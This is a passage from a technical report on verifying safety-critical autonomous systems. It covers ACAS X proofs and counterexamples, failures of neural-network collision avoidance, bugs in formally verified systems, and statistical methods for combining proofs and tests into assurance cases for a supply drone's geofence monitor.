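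Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, the team found about 15 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. At each one, the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% include points at which no advice was provably safe, so they are not all safe. The 2.3% figure counts rare situations as much as common ones, so it is not a failure rate.

In one counterexample, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 feet a second. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher, is descending towards it at the same rate, and they will meet in about 22 seconds. If both continue, they will pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft gains only another 155 feet while levelling off.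 The other aircraft descends about 1,110 feet, and they meet with less than 70 feet between them vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, which the developers then worked to improve.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the developers had independently found a similar fault in simulation. The fault is therefore unlikely to have come from a mistake in either method.

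Tests also exposed a weakness in the proof. The team turned many of the proof's counterexamples into test encounters for the complete system, and ACAS X escaped many of them by changing its advice a few seconds later. The proof had assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice indefinitely. The team therefore proved a second condition, under which advice is acceptable if a later correction can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots react and how sharply they manoeuvre. The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention, because ACAS X may be unable to recover from them.

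The proof still assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft flying in a straight line at constant speed. The comparison covered only the stored points, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight to calculate its advice. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives a later proof that allows the other pilot to make independent decisions, including confused ones.

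The safe regions were a useful check on the table partly because they came from a different model. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) had calculated the probability of various undesirable events from a model based on the designers' own. Jeannin and colleagues point out that this analysis inherits many of the designers' assumptions, including errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. An analysis like this can agree with the designers when both are wrong.

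### The neural version of ACAS Xu

The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) used constraint solving to check ten properties of these networks.

Some properties held. For example, 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. One counterexample showed that a network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring output when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it failed in 35 of 36 networks. These networks broke the rule because they are strongly biased towards repeating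 their previous advice. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

Each of these properties concerns a single answer from a network, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of answers and how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to check whether the aircraft could have got there from beyond the system's range. They usually found a real failure in under a minute, even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the networks' answers instantly and the other aircraft flew straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back.

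Bak and Tran then ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. About 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision, and in all of these the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu was flying no faster than 452 feet a second. Their backward search had found a failure at 882 feet a second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million simulations produced about seven near collisions, all below 344 feet a second, while the backward search found one at 964. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet a second.

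They proved safety for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, but only for a modified system that rounds its inputs before the networks receive them. They studied an early prototype, so their results don't show that any version in service is unsafe.

### Faults found in flight

Developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, the airliner version. Because the aircraft had to stay safely apart, they couldn't fly the most dangerous counterexamples. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they used the flights to correct the simulation, collect pilots' opinions of the alerts and identify performance problems.

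A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States then showed that the developers needed to change the early warnings about nearby traffic and adjust the programs that track other aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues had assumed perfect knowledge of every aircraft's position, and Lee and colleagues had simulated sensors without noise, so neither team could easily have found faults in tracking.

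### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can give a completely reliable guarantee of what a physical machine will do. He called such a guarantee "not even a theoretical possibility". An algorithm is an abstract object, so mathematicians can prove things about it from definitions alone. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, and claims about what it will cause need evidence from observation. A worn part or a stray current could make any of those claims false.

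Ten computer scientists complained to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field. The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in 1989, arguing that all applied mathematics has this limit. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and someone else has to check the steel.

Fetzer is right that a proof can't guarantee how the machine will behave. But a proof can reduce a vague question, such as whether the supply aircraft will ever cross the fence, to a list of narrower ones that testers can investigate. How much this helps depends on where the remaining failures are.

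### Where proved systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems whose developers had proved the central parts correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved parts to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. In one system, the proof assumed that a message would never arrive twice, but real networks sometimes deliver duplicates. Three other bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

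These results support Fetzer's warning, but they also show that proof worked where the developers applied it. They suggest that testers should focus on the boundary between proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. On the supply aircraft, a good place to start is the program that passes position readings to the monitor. If it sends feet where the monitor expects metres, the aircraft will seem to be more than three times as far from the fence as it is.

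Rounding can also invalidate the many neural-network proofs that assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images where a tool could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's label. Near the limit of the permitted changes, they found altered images that the network did label differently. Katz and colleagues had already warned that their own tool used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that limit the error but don't guarantee a correct result. Bak and Tran largely avoid the problem by running the actual network on each rounded input instead of reasoning about its arithmetic. Testers can likewise run a network on the real flight computer with inputs close to the limit of what a tool has proved.

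### Disagreement as a finding

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2020), Webster and colleagues used three methods on one task, in which a robot hands a part to a person. The robot should let go only if the person is ready, which it judges from where they are looking, where their hand is and whether they are pulling on the part.

The team used a model checker to examine every sequence of events in a simplified version of the task. A simulation added movement and geometry. Live trials added real sensors and people, who don't always behave as modelled. When the results disagreed, the team took this as a sign that a model, a requirement or a test didn't represent the task properly. They made corrections and repeated the work until the results agreed.

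Suppose a model checker calculates that a handover has a 97% chance of success, but only 60 of 100 live trials succeed. The robot's sensors may be worse than the model assumes, people may move their hands more than it allows, or the testers may be counting slow handovers as failures although the requirement sets no time limit. Each explanation calls for a different correction, so the team has to examine the 40 failures to find out which apply.

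Agreement between a proof and a test is weaker evidence if they share an input. If the supply aircraft's proof and simulation take the braking figure from the same data sheet, they will agree even if the figure is wrong.

### Turn counterexamples into test cases

Zheng and colleagues recommend using formal constraints to guide the tests and test failures to correct the formal models. The supply aircraft's engineers can start with a counterexample from their model checker, in which the emergency program for a low battery takes over from the monitor at the fence and then flies the aircraft across it.

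Testers should reproduce this first in simulation, then in the air. For the flight test, they can draw the fence across an empty range, alter the battery reading as the aircraft approaches the fence, and watch what happens.

- If the aircraft crosses the fence, the fault is real and the engineers have to repair it.
- If the aircraft stops in time, the model probably lacks something. The emergency program might refuse landing sites beyond the fence, for example. The engineers should add that rule to the model and run the checker again, much as Jeannin and colleagues allowed for later advice.
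- If the testers can't bring the situation about, they should find out what prevents it. The engineers can then add that to the proof assumptions, and it will need a test of its own.

Testers should also report trial failures to the engineers who wrote the proof. Suppose the aircraft starts its stopping sequence 60 metres from the fence at 20 m/s and ends up nearly 3 metres outside. If the flight log shows that it braked at only 3.8 m/s², the proof is still valid but its assumption about braking is false. If the log shows that every assumption held, there must be a mistake in the proof, the model, the program or the log. Then the team should stop relying on the proof until it finds the mistake, however many earlier flights went well.

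### Turn specifications into pass/fail checks

A tester who judges 200 flights by eye will probably be inconsistent. A program can instead check every flight log against the formula for R1, H(distance > 0), as it does for simulated flights, using the position from an independent recorder.

The program can also calculate how close each flight came to failing. For R1, this is the aircraft's shortest distance to the fence. An aircraft that stopped 30 centimetres inside the fence has passed, but the testers would want to know why it came so close.

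Testers can also check the steps of the proof against the log. The fence proof depends on the spare distance never falling below zero, and testers can calculate that distance at every moment. Suppose the aircraft starts to brake at 20 m/s with 45 metres left. It needs 50 metres at the assumed 4 m/s², so the spare distance is −5 metres and the check fails. With a headwind, it might brake at 4.65 m/s² and stop 2 metres inside the fence. The flight would then satisfy R1, but braking that late on a calm day would take the aircraft outside the fence.

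Baras and colleagues use the same requirements for the proofs, the simulation checks and the run-time monitors on their ground robot. A design has to pass all three. This keeps the teams from testing one version of a requirement and proving another, but a mistake in a shared requirement will affect all three methods.

### Turn proof assumptions into test objectives

Each assumption in the fence proof should have a test that could show it to be false.

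| Proof assumption | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft loses at least 4 m/s of speed every second | Measure stops with a full load, a weak battery and a tailwind | Any stop with weaker braking |
| The measured distance to the fence is at most 8 metres too great | Compare it with an accurate independent receiver, with and without jamming | Any larger error in that direction |
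| The aircraft starts to slow within 0.5 seconds | Time the delay while the computer is at its busiest | Any longer delay |
| No other program cancels the stop | Trigger every other emergency during a stop | Any cancelled stop |
| The fence on the map is in the right place | Survey its corners on the ground | Any corner that lies further out on the map than on the ground |

Stopping distance depends heavily on the braking figure. At 3 m/s² instead of 4, braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 metres, so the aircraft needs about 77 metres to stop rather than 60. If the planner also accelerates the aircraft during the delay, the weaker braking raises the total from about 66 metres to 84.

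If testers make 59 stops and braking exceeds 4 m/s² every time, the rule for trials without a failure lets them say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops meet the assumption. The 50 fence flights that the Army might keep after accepting a proof would support a claim of about 94% at the same confidence, so nine more would be enough to reach 95%.

But the proof holds only if every stop meets the assumption, and up to 1 in 20 might still fall short. Raising the claim to 99% takes 299 stops. The engineers can also lower the braking figure in the proof. If they assume 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, the stopping distance rises from 60 metres to about 67. The proof works for any positive braking rate, so they don't have to redo it. But the monitor would have to act 7 metres earlier, and each extra metre adds 2 aborted deliveries per 1,000, so another 14 per 1,000 would be aborted.

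If the lowest deceleration in the 59 stops is 3.9 m/s², the original assumption is false, but the same rule applies to the lowest value in the sample, whatever it is. The testers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops will reach 3.9 m/s² or more. At that deceleration, the stopping distance is just over 61 metres.

Testers should report the measured decelerations as well as the number of passes. Fifty-nine stops between 4.6 and 5.4 m/s² are more reassuring than 59 between 4.0 and 4.1, although both sets count as 59 passes out of 59. Testers should also run many of the stops in the conditions that weaken braking most.

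## Combine proofs and test results in one judgement

One Army official must decide whether to accept the supply aircraft. The evidence may include a proof about the fence monitor, 59 measured stops, 200 staged encounters at the fence and a field exercise with 300 deliveries. These are hard to combine because the proof covers every case only if its assumptions hold, the measured stops test just one of those assumptions, and the field exercise hardly involves the fence.

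### Set out the argument

An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind a judgement so that other people can challenge it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, want US military programmes to build one for each AI system. The main claim would be that the system, used within its defined scope, achieves its purpose "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". They worry that separate reviews can each approve a system and miss a flaw that none of them covers. For example, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts while security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and neither would notice that a doctored camera image can make the robot move dangerously.

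Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which dates from 1998. As *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) explains, the engineer breaks a goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly, and records the context, the assumptions and the reason for each step. In words, a short case for R1 might run as follows.

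1. Claim: the aircraft never leaves the fenced area in the wind, loads and jamming for which the Army has approved it.
2. Argument: wherever the planner flies, the monitor orders a stop early enough, and the aircraft can stop in the distance left.
3. Evidence about the order: the proof, and a check that the compiled program behaves like the one the engineers proved correct.
4. Evidence about the stop: measured braking, position errors and delays, and a survey of the fence's corners.
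5. Evidence that the parts work together: 200 staged encounters without an escape.
6. Doubts: some future stop might be weaker than any the testers measured, an enemy might shift the measured position by more than 8 metres, and the proof tool might have a bug.

The company has little reason to volunteer the doubts, so the testers should write them. Yan and colleagues have automated much of the third item. Their software turns requirements in restricted English into formulas, as NASA's FRET does, then runs a model checker or theorem prover on them and adds the results to the case. This saves clerical work, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence outweighs the doubts, and the diagram doesn't show how much weight to give each.

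### One tested channel and one proved channel

British nuclear regulators had to make such a judgement in the early 1990s. The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary is hard-wired and much simpler.

According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the plant's safety case originally required the primary system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor has to shut down. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the new figure because of the quality of the development work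 and extensive analysis of the code, and statistical testing later supported it. But it was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

The reactor also prompted Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), which works out what can be claimed for such a pair. Let p be the probability that the complicated, tested channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Then the probability that the pair fails on a randomly chosen demand is at most p × q.

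Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar product for a monitor that watches another system, as the fence monitor does. The planner heads for the fence on at most 1 flight in 1,000, so p = 1/1,000. Suppose the assessors think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor, its sensor or the rotors it commands are imperfect.

1. The aircraft escapes only if the planner heads for the fence and the monitor fails to stop it.
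2. A perfect monitor never fails, so an escape requires an imperfect one.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect monitor fails at every encounter.
4. The chance of an escape is then at most the chance that the planner heads for the fence and the monitor is imperfect, which is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 flights.

### What has to be independent

The multiplication in the last step is valid if, once p and q are known, whether the monitor is imperfect is independent of whether the planner heads for the fence on this flight. This condition holds because a flawed monitor is equally flawed on every flight, so the flaw can't be more common on flights where the planner goes wrong.

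Two failure rates can't be multiplied so easily, because the same conditions can make both channels fail. Suppose 1% of flights are gusty, and each of two ordinary channels fails on 10% of gusty flights and on no others. Each channel then fails on 1 flight in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But if the channels fail independently of each other on gusty flights, both fail on 1 flight in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

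A second kind of dependence arises because nobody knows p and q exactly. An assessor who sees the planner make mistakes in tests may wonder whether the company understood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less too. Suppose the assessor thinks the company is equally likely to be good (p = 0.0005 and q = 0.005) or poor (p = 0.0015 and q = 0.015). The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the product is 1.25 in 100,000, a quarter higher than the 1 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, say that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby think independence is plausible for a monitor, because it is very different from the system it watches, but only after allowing separately for any parts the two share.

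For two protection channels, they add an allowance, C, for faults common to both, which makes the bound roughly C + p × q. British nuclear guidance recommends setting C to at least 1 in 100,000. At that minimum, the fence figure becomes 2 in 100,000. If better testing and proof reduced p and q to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

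Shared faults do happen. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had judged healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate unit detected the low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that alarm unless both control computers had failed. On the supply aircraft, the obvious shared part is the position sensor. If jamming misled both the planner and the monitor on 1 flight in 10,000 and sent the aircraft over the fence, the rate of those escapes alone would be ten times the calculated product.

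An alternative result, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, doesn't require beliefs about p and q to be independent. Assessors multiply the two claimed limits and add the doubts about them. If 2,995 good flights make the testers 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, and the experts are 90% confident that q is below 1 in 100, the assessors can be at least 85% confident that the aircraft escapes less than once in 100,000 flights. This leaves up to a 15% chance that the true figure is worse, with no limit on how much worse.

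### Where the 1 in 100 comes from

Littlewood and Rushby treat q as a judgement, informed by how well the specification captures the real danger, how much of the channel the proof covers, and whether any test has failed. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They used 1 in 100 in their example because nobody had experience of making such judgements, and said they had "little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

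The number q can be read as the share of imperfect monitors among all those the company might have produced for this task with the same people and methods. Estimating that share by counting is nearly hopeless. By the rule for trials without a failure, showing that it is below 1 in 100 takes 299 earlier monitors, all known to be perfect, and nobody can be sure that even one is.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives another reason for caution. It quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Other researchers have looked for better evidence for q. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the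 Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check whether confidence that software has no faults predicts failure-free operation.

The best evidence that small values can be right comes from airliners. Regulators let software developed to the strictest standards control functions that must fail less than once in a billion hours. No test could demonstrate that rate, but Littlewood and Rushby say experience has supported the regulators' decision. They suggest the standards work by making perfection likely. This is encouraging for the fence monitor, which is far simpler than most airliner software, but only if the company takes as much care.

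A proof about the program doesn't by itself make q small, because the channel also includes the brakes and the sensor. Even after 59 measured stops, up to 1 stop in 20 could be weaker than the proof assumes. The monitor is imperfect if any possible stop is weak enough to let the aircraft cross the fence. The engineers therefore need a braking figure so low that an expert would be 99% confident that no stop will ever fall below it. The expert can base that judgement on both the measured stops and knowledge of what limits the rotors' thrust.

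### Add the trials to the belief

The two-channel bound does not use the 200 staged encounters. Bayesian inference can include them, because it starts with a belief about the failure probability and updates that belief after each trial. In principle, an expert should state how likely every possible failure probability is before the trials begin, but Bishop and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to do this for even one or two values. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns against filling the gaps with convenient assumptions, because the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions when there are few or no failures.

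Conservative Bayesian inference uses only what the expert is willing to say. It considers every set of starting beliefs consistent with that statement and takes the one with the worst result. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. This doesn't support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000, because the remaining 1% of the expert's belief could all be that the system fails every time. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100. To support 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert's doubt would have to be below 1 in 1,000.

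Trials help much more if the expert also gives some probability to perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) worked out how to combine evidence of this kind with evidence about failure rates, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Let h be the probability, before any trials, that the failure probability is exactly zero. Put the rest of the belief on some failure probability x. After n trials without a failure, the expected failure probability is

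(1 − h)·x·(1 − x)ⁿ / [h + (1 − h)·(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor then uses the value of x that makes this largest. A system with a large x would almost certainly have failed in the trials, and one with a very small x does little harm, so the worst value lies in between.

With h = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst x is about 0.00104. A system with that failure probability has a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, so the 10% belief in a faulty system shrinks to 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, compared with 0.9 for a perfect one. The chance that the system is faulty is now 0.035/0.935, or about 3.8%, and multiplying this by 0.00104 gives an expected failure probability of about 0.00004. With h = 0.5, the expected failure probability is 0.00028. An expert who started by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would get about 0.001.

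| Failure-free trials | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 | h = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 200 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

When h = 0, the formula reduces to x, which can be anything up to 1, so it gives no useful bound. An expert who rules out perfection and says nothing else might be certain that the system fails 99% of the time, and no number of successful trials could change that belief.

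The first row of the table repeats the two-channel argument, because with no trials the worst case is 1 − h, which is q. If h is 0.99, the 200 staged encounters reduce the expected chance that the monitor fails at an encounter from 1 in 100 to 1 in 54,000. With a planner that heads for the fence on 1 flight in 1,000, the aircraft would escape about once in 54 million flights. This figure holds only if the staged encounters resemble real ones and the testers judged each one correctly. It also excludes faults common to the planner and the monitor, and the allowance for those, 1 in 100,000, is now over 500 times as large as the rest of the risk. More flights at the fence would barely change the total, so the testers should spend their time on the position sensor.

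A claim that a driverless car is perfect isn't believable, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from weaker claims, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and allows for failures during the trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also sets a minimum failure rate, because mechanical parts sometimes break however good the software is. It finds that fairly high confidence before testing could reduce the miles needed to a feasible number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews other studies of this kind, which identify circumstances in which no feasible amount of driving is enough. The two findings are compatible. When a safety argument relies mainly on the starting confidence, it is only as strong as the reasons for that confidence.

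### When two arguments share a doubt

Evaluators can also treat a proof and a series of tests as two separate arguments for one claim. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood take this idea from engineers who build redundant systems. The two arguments have different weak points because the proof depends on a correct specification, while the tests depend on a reliable oracle, the person or program that decides whether each trial passed.

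Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much the second argument adds. The claim in their model is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In one example, 4,602 tests without a failure leave a 12% doubt about the claim, and so does a successful proof. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a useful reduction. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, but that assumes they are independent, and a misunderstanding that makes the specification wrong is likely to make the test oracle wrong too.

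In one of their stranger examples, an expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up only 67% confident. The expert's starting beliefs implied about seven failures in that many tests, so seeing none suggests that the oracle is missing them. If the oracle is wrong, then the specification probably is too, and the expert expects a system built to a wrong specification to be worse.

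In another example, a successful proof reduces confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This expert thought the system had less than a 1% chance of being perfect, even with a correct specification, so a successful proof is surprising. Either the system is one of the rare perfect ones, or the specification is wrong, in which case any system would pass under the model's assumptions. The proof therefore raises the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. Since a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, the 10,006 passed tests are now much weaker evidence than before.

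Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers look implausible, but the examples still describe a real danger. In the fence example, the proof and the program that judges the flight logs might use the same wrong map. Every flight that passed would then make officials more confident. A ground survey of the corners would be more useful than another hundred such flights.

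R1 avoids some of these oddities because it contains the word "never". Littlewood and Wright prove that failure-free tests can't reduce confidence in a claim that the system is perfect, with or without a successful proof.

### Whether to report a single figure

These methods all produce a number. Nešić (2021) describes the practice of calculating the belief in a safety claim and treating the claim as true if the result exceeds a set threshold. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations and field records differ in strength and depend on different things, and that assessors shouldn't combine them into one confidence score. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also argue that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement. They want assessors to look separately at the positive case for the claim, the negative case against it and the doubts that remain.

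Two aircraft with the same score can depend on their proofs to different degrees. In a hypothetical example, the first aircraft has p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, and the second has p = 1/100 and q = 1/1,000, so both score 1 in 100,000. If somebody finds a mistake in the proof, the bound rises to 1 escape in 1,000 flights for the first aircraft and 1 in 100 for the second. An official who had seen only the score would not know which aircraft needed the better proof.

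A pass mark can also reward a company for withholding evidence. If the threshold in Littlewood and Wright's last example were 99%, the company would pass by submitting only its tests and fail by adding its successful proof.

The usual reply is that officials weigh the evidence anyway, and that with numbers they do it openly. The regulators at Sizewell B reached a decision that later tests supported, but an outsider could not have checked their reasoning or applied it to the next reactor. Numbers also help testers decide what to do next. Without the calculation, few people would have guessed that common faults matter 500 times as much as the rest of the fence argument. A conservative method can also tolerate a poor guess at h better than one might expect. If the right value is 0.9 rather than 0.99, the result after 200 encounters worsens from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 5,100, but the planner and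 monitor together still allow only about 1 escape in 5 million flights.

That last reply works only for errors in h, not for a shared fault that nobody has included. Littlewood and Wright themselves see their surprising results as a strong warning against naively trusting such numerical models.

Rushby's involvement on both sides suggests that the dispute is narrower than it looks. The product p × q puts an upper limit on the chance of one kind of failure, given stated inputs. It does not rate the whole case. The Army could reasonably ask for such a figure for R1, provided that p, q, the number of trials and the allowance for common faults appear beside it. It should not ask for one figure covering R1, R2 and R3, because punctual deliveries would offset escapes over the fence in an average.

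### When the proof and the tests conflict

Suppose the aircraft crosses the fence in 1 of the 200 staged encounters, although nobody has found a mistake in the proof. Under Littlewood and Rushby's rule, a single failure disproves the claim that the monitor is perfect, and the company has to replace the monitor. If it kept the old one, q would be 1, and the bound on escapes would rise from 1 in 100,000 flights to 1 in 1,000. The same applies if the analysis finds a real fault after hundreds of good flights.

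Conservative Bayesian inference also sets h to zero, but it can still use the trials if the experts state their beliefs about failure rates above zero. Without that, the testers can use ordinary statistics. One failure in 200 trials supports a failure probability below about 2.4% per encounter with 95% confidence. Multiplying that bound by the planner's 1 in 1,000 gives roughly 1 escape in 43,000 flights. Before the failure, the expected figure was 1 in 54 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a bound and the second is an average over beliefs, but a single failed flight has clearly removed most of what the proof contributed.

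In the two-legged argument, a failure in testing refutes the claim of perfection, but a more modest claim about the failure rate may survive. That weaker claim might not matter in practice, as Littlewood and Wright note that the British nuclear industry would find such a failure unacceptable whatever the statistics implied.

Zheng and colleagues would have the engineers find the cause, correct the model and repeat only the proofs that relied on it, leaving the other evidence in place. This is the most useful advice for repairing the aircraft, but it doesn't give the official a figure in the meantime. The Army should use the figure from the stricter methods until the engineers have found the cause.

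A counterexample from a proof tool needs checking before anyone sets q to 1. Many of the counterexamples for ACAS X disappeared once the model included later advice to the pilot. A proof attempt that runs out of computing time gives no reason to raise h, but it doesn't conflict with the test results, which count as much as they did before.

### Why proof adds little to R3

For R3, h is zero because nobody believes that every delivery will be useful under jamming and in bad weather. A proof therefore can't provide the starting belief that the fence calculation depended on. The same is true of R2, because the landing network is known to make mistakes.

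The company could replace "useful" with something provable, such as a program that always turns back if it predicts an arrival more than 30 minutes late. Somebody would then have to check how well the rule matches what the medics need. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this kind of match varies from one occasion to the next, so it has to be measured as a rate, and perfection is the wrong concept for it.

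They give the example of an American Airlines flight in May 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign of a fault in the aircraft's data connections. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor had done exactly what its designers specified, so a proof that its program met the specification would have been valid but would not have prevented the reset.

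Proof can still remove some software faults that delay deliveries. Suppose 30 of the 300 deliveries in the field exercise weren't useful: 14 because of weather, 9 because of jamming, 5 because soldiers had entered the wrong destination and 2 because of software faults. Proving all the software correct would save at most those 2 deliveries, raising the share of useful deliveries from 90% to 90.7%. An exercise of that size measures the share only to within about 3 percentage points, so the evaluators probably couldn't detect the improvement.

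## Keep the evidence valid after changes and fielding

An official who accepts the supply aircraft is accepting the version that the testers flew. If the company retrains the landing network a month later, the fence proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the network, but the trial landings tested only the old network. Evidence can also stop being valid without any change to the aircraft, for example if the Army sends it somewhere snowy after trials without snow.

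| Change | Fence proof | 59 measured stops | 299 trial landings | Planner's rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the landing network | Stands | Stand | Apply only to the old network | Stands |
| The company retrains the planner | Stands | Stand | Mostly stand, if the aircraft approaches sites as before | Applies only to the old planner |
| A new compiler translates the monitor's program | Stands for the source code, but engineers must recheck the compiled program | Stand | Stand | Stands |
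| The aircraft gets a heavier battery | Stands if the assumed braking still holds | Need repeating | Mostly stand | Mostly stands |
| The Army moves the aircraft to a snowy region | Stands if its assumptions hold in the cold | Need repeating in the cold | Don't cover snow | Doubtful |

The fence proof still holds with a new planner because it covers any command a planner could send, but the estimated escape rate depends on how often the planner heads for the fence. Until someone measures how often the new planner does this, the cautious assumption is that it does so on every flight. The 200 staged encounters then support an estimated rate of about 1 escape in 54,000 flights instead of 1 in 54 million, before the allowance for shared faults.

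Engineers can also break a proof assumption without changing the monitor. If a larger landing network slows the computer it shares with the monitor, the aircraft may no longer start to slow down within the half second that the proof assumes. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which separates critical from noncritical software. Isolation limits how far a change can spread, but the testers should still time the monitor after each update.

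### Repeat only the proofs that a change affects

After an update, a team can rerun every proof and test, rerun only those the change affects, or reuse old results but give them less weight. Rerunning a finished proof mostly takes computer time, so it may be practical to rerun all the proofs overnight, whereas flying 299 landings takes about 100 hours for each version. Old landings can be given partial weight as evidence for the new version, but an old proof can't, because it either covers that version or doesn't.

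When a full rerun would take too long, engineers can use incremental re-verification:

1. They record everything each proof used, including the source code, the compiler, the specification and the assumptions.
2. After an update, a program compares each item with the record.
3. If an assumed number has changed, they put the new number into the formula. If code has changed, they redo the proof for that part.
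4. They check that the new part still does what the other proofs assume it does.

The inspection rover's battery proof, for example, relied on two components each meeting its own requirement. Engineers who replaced one component would only have to prove that the new one met the same requirement.

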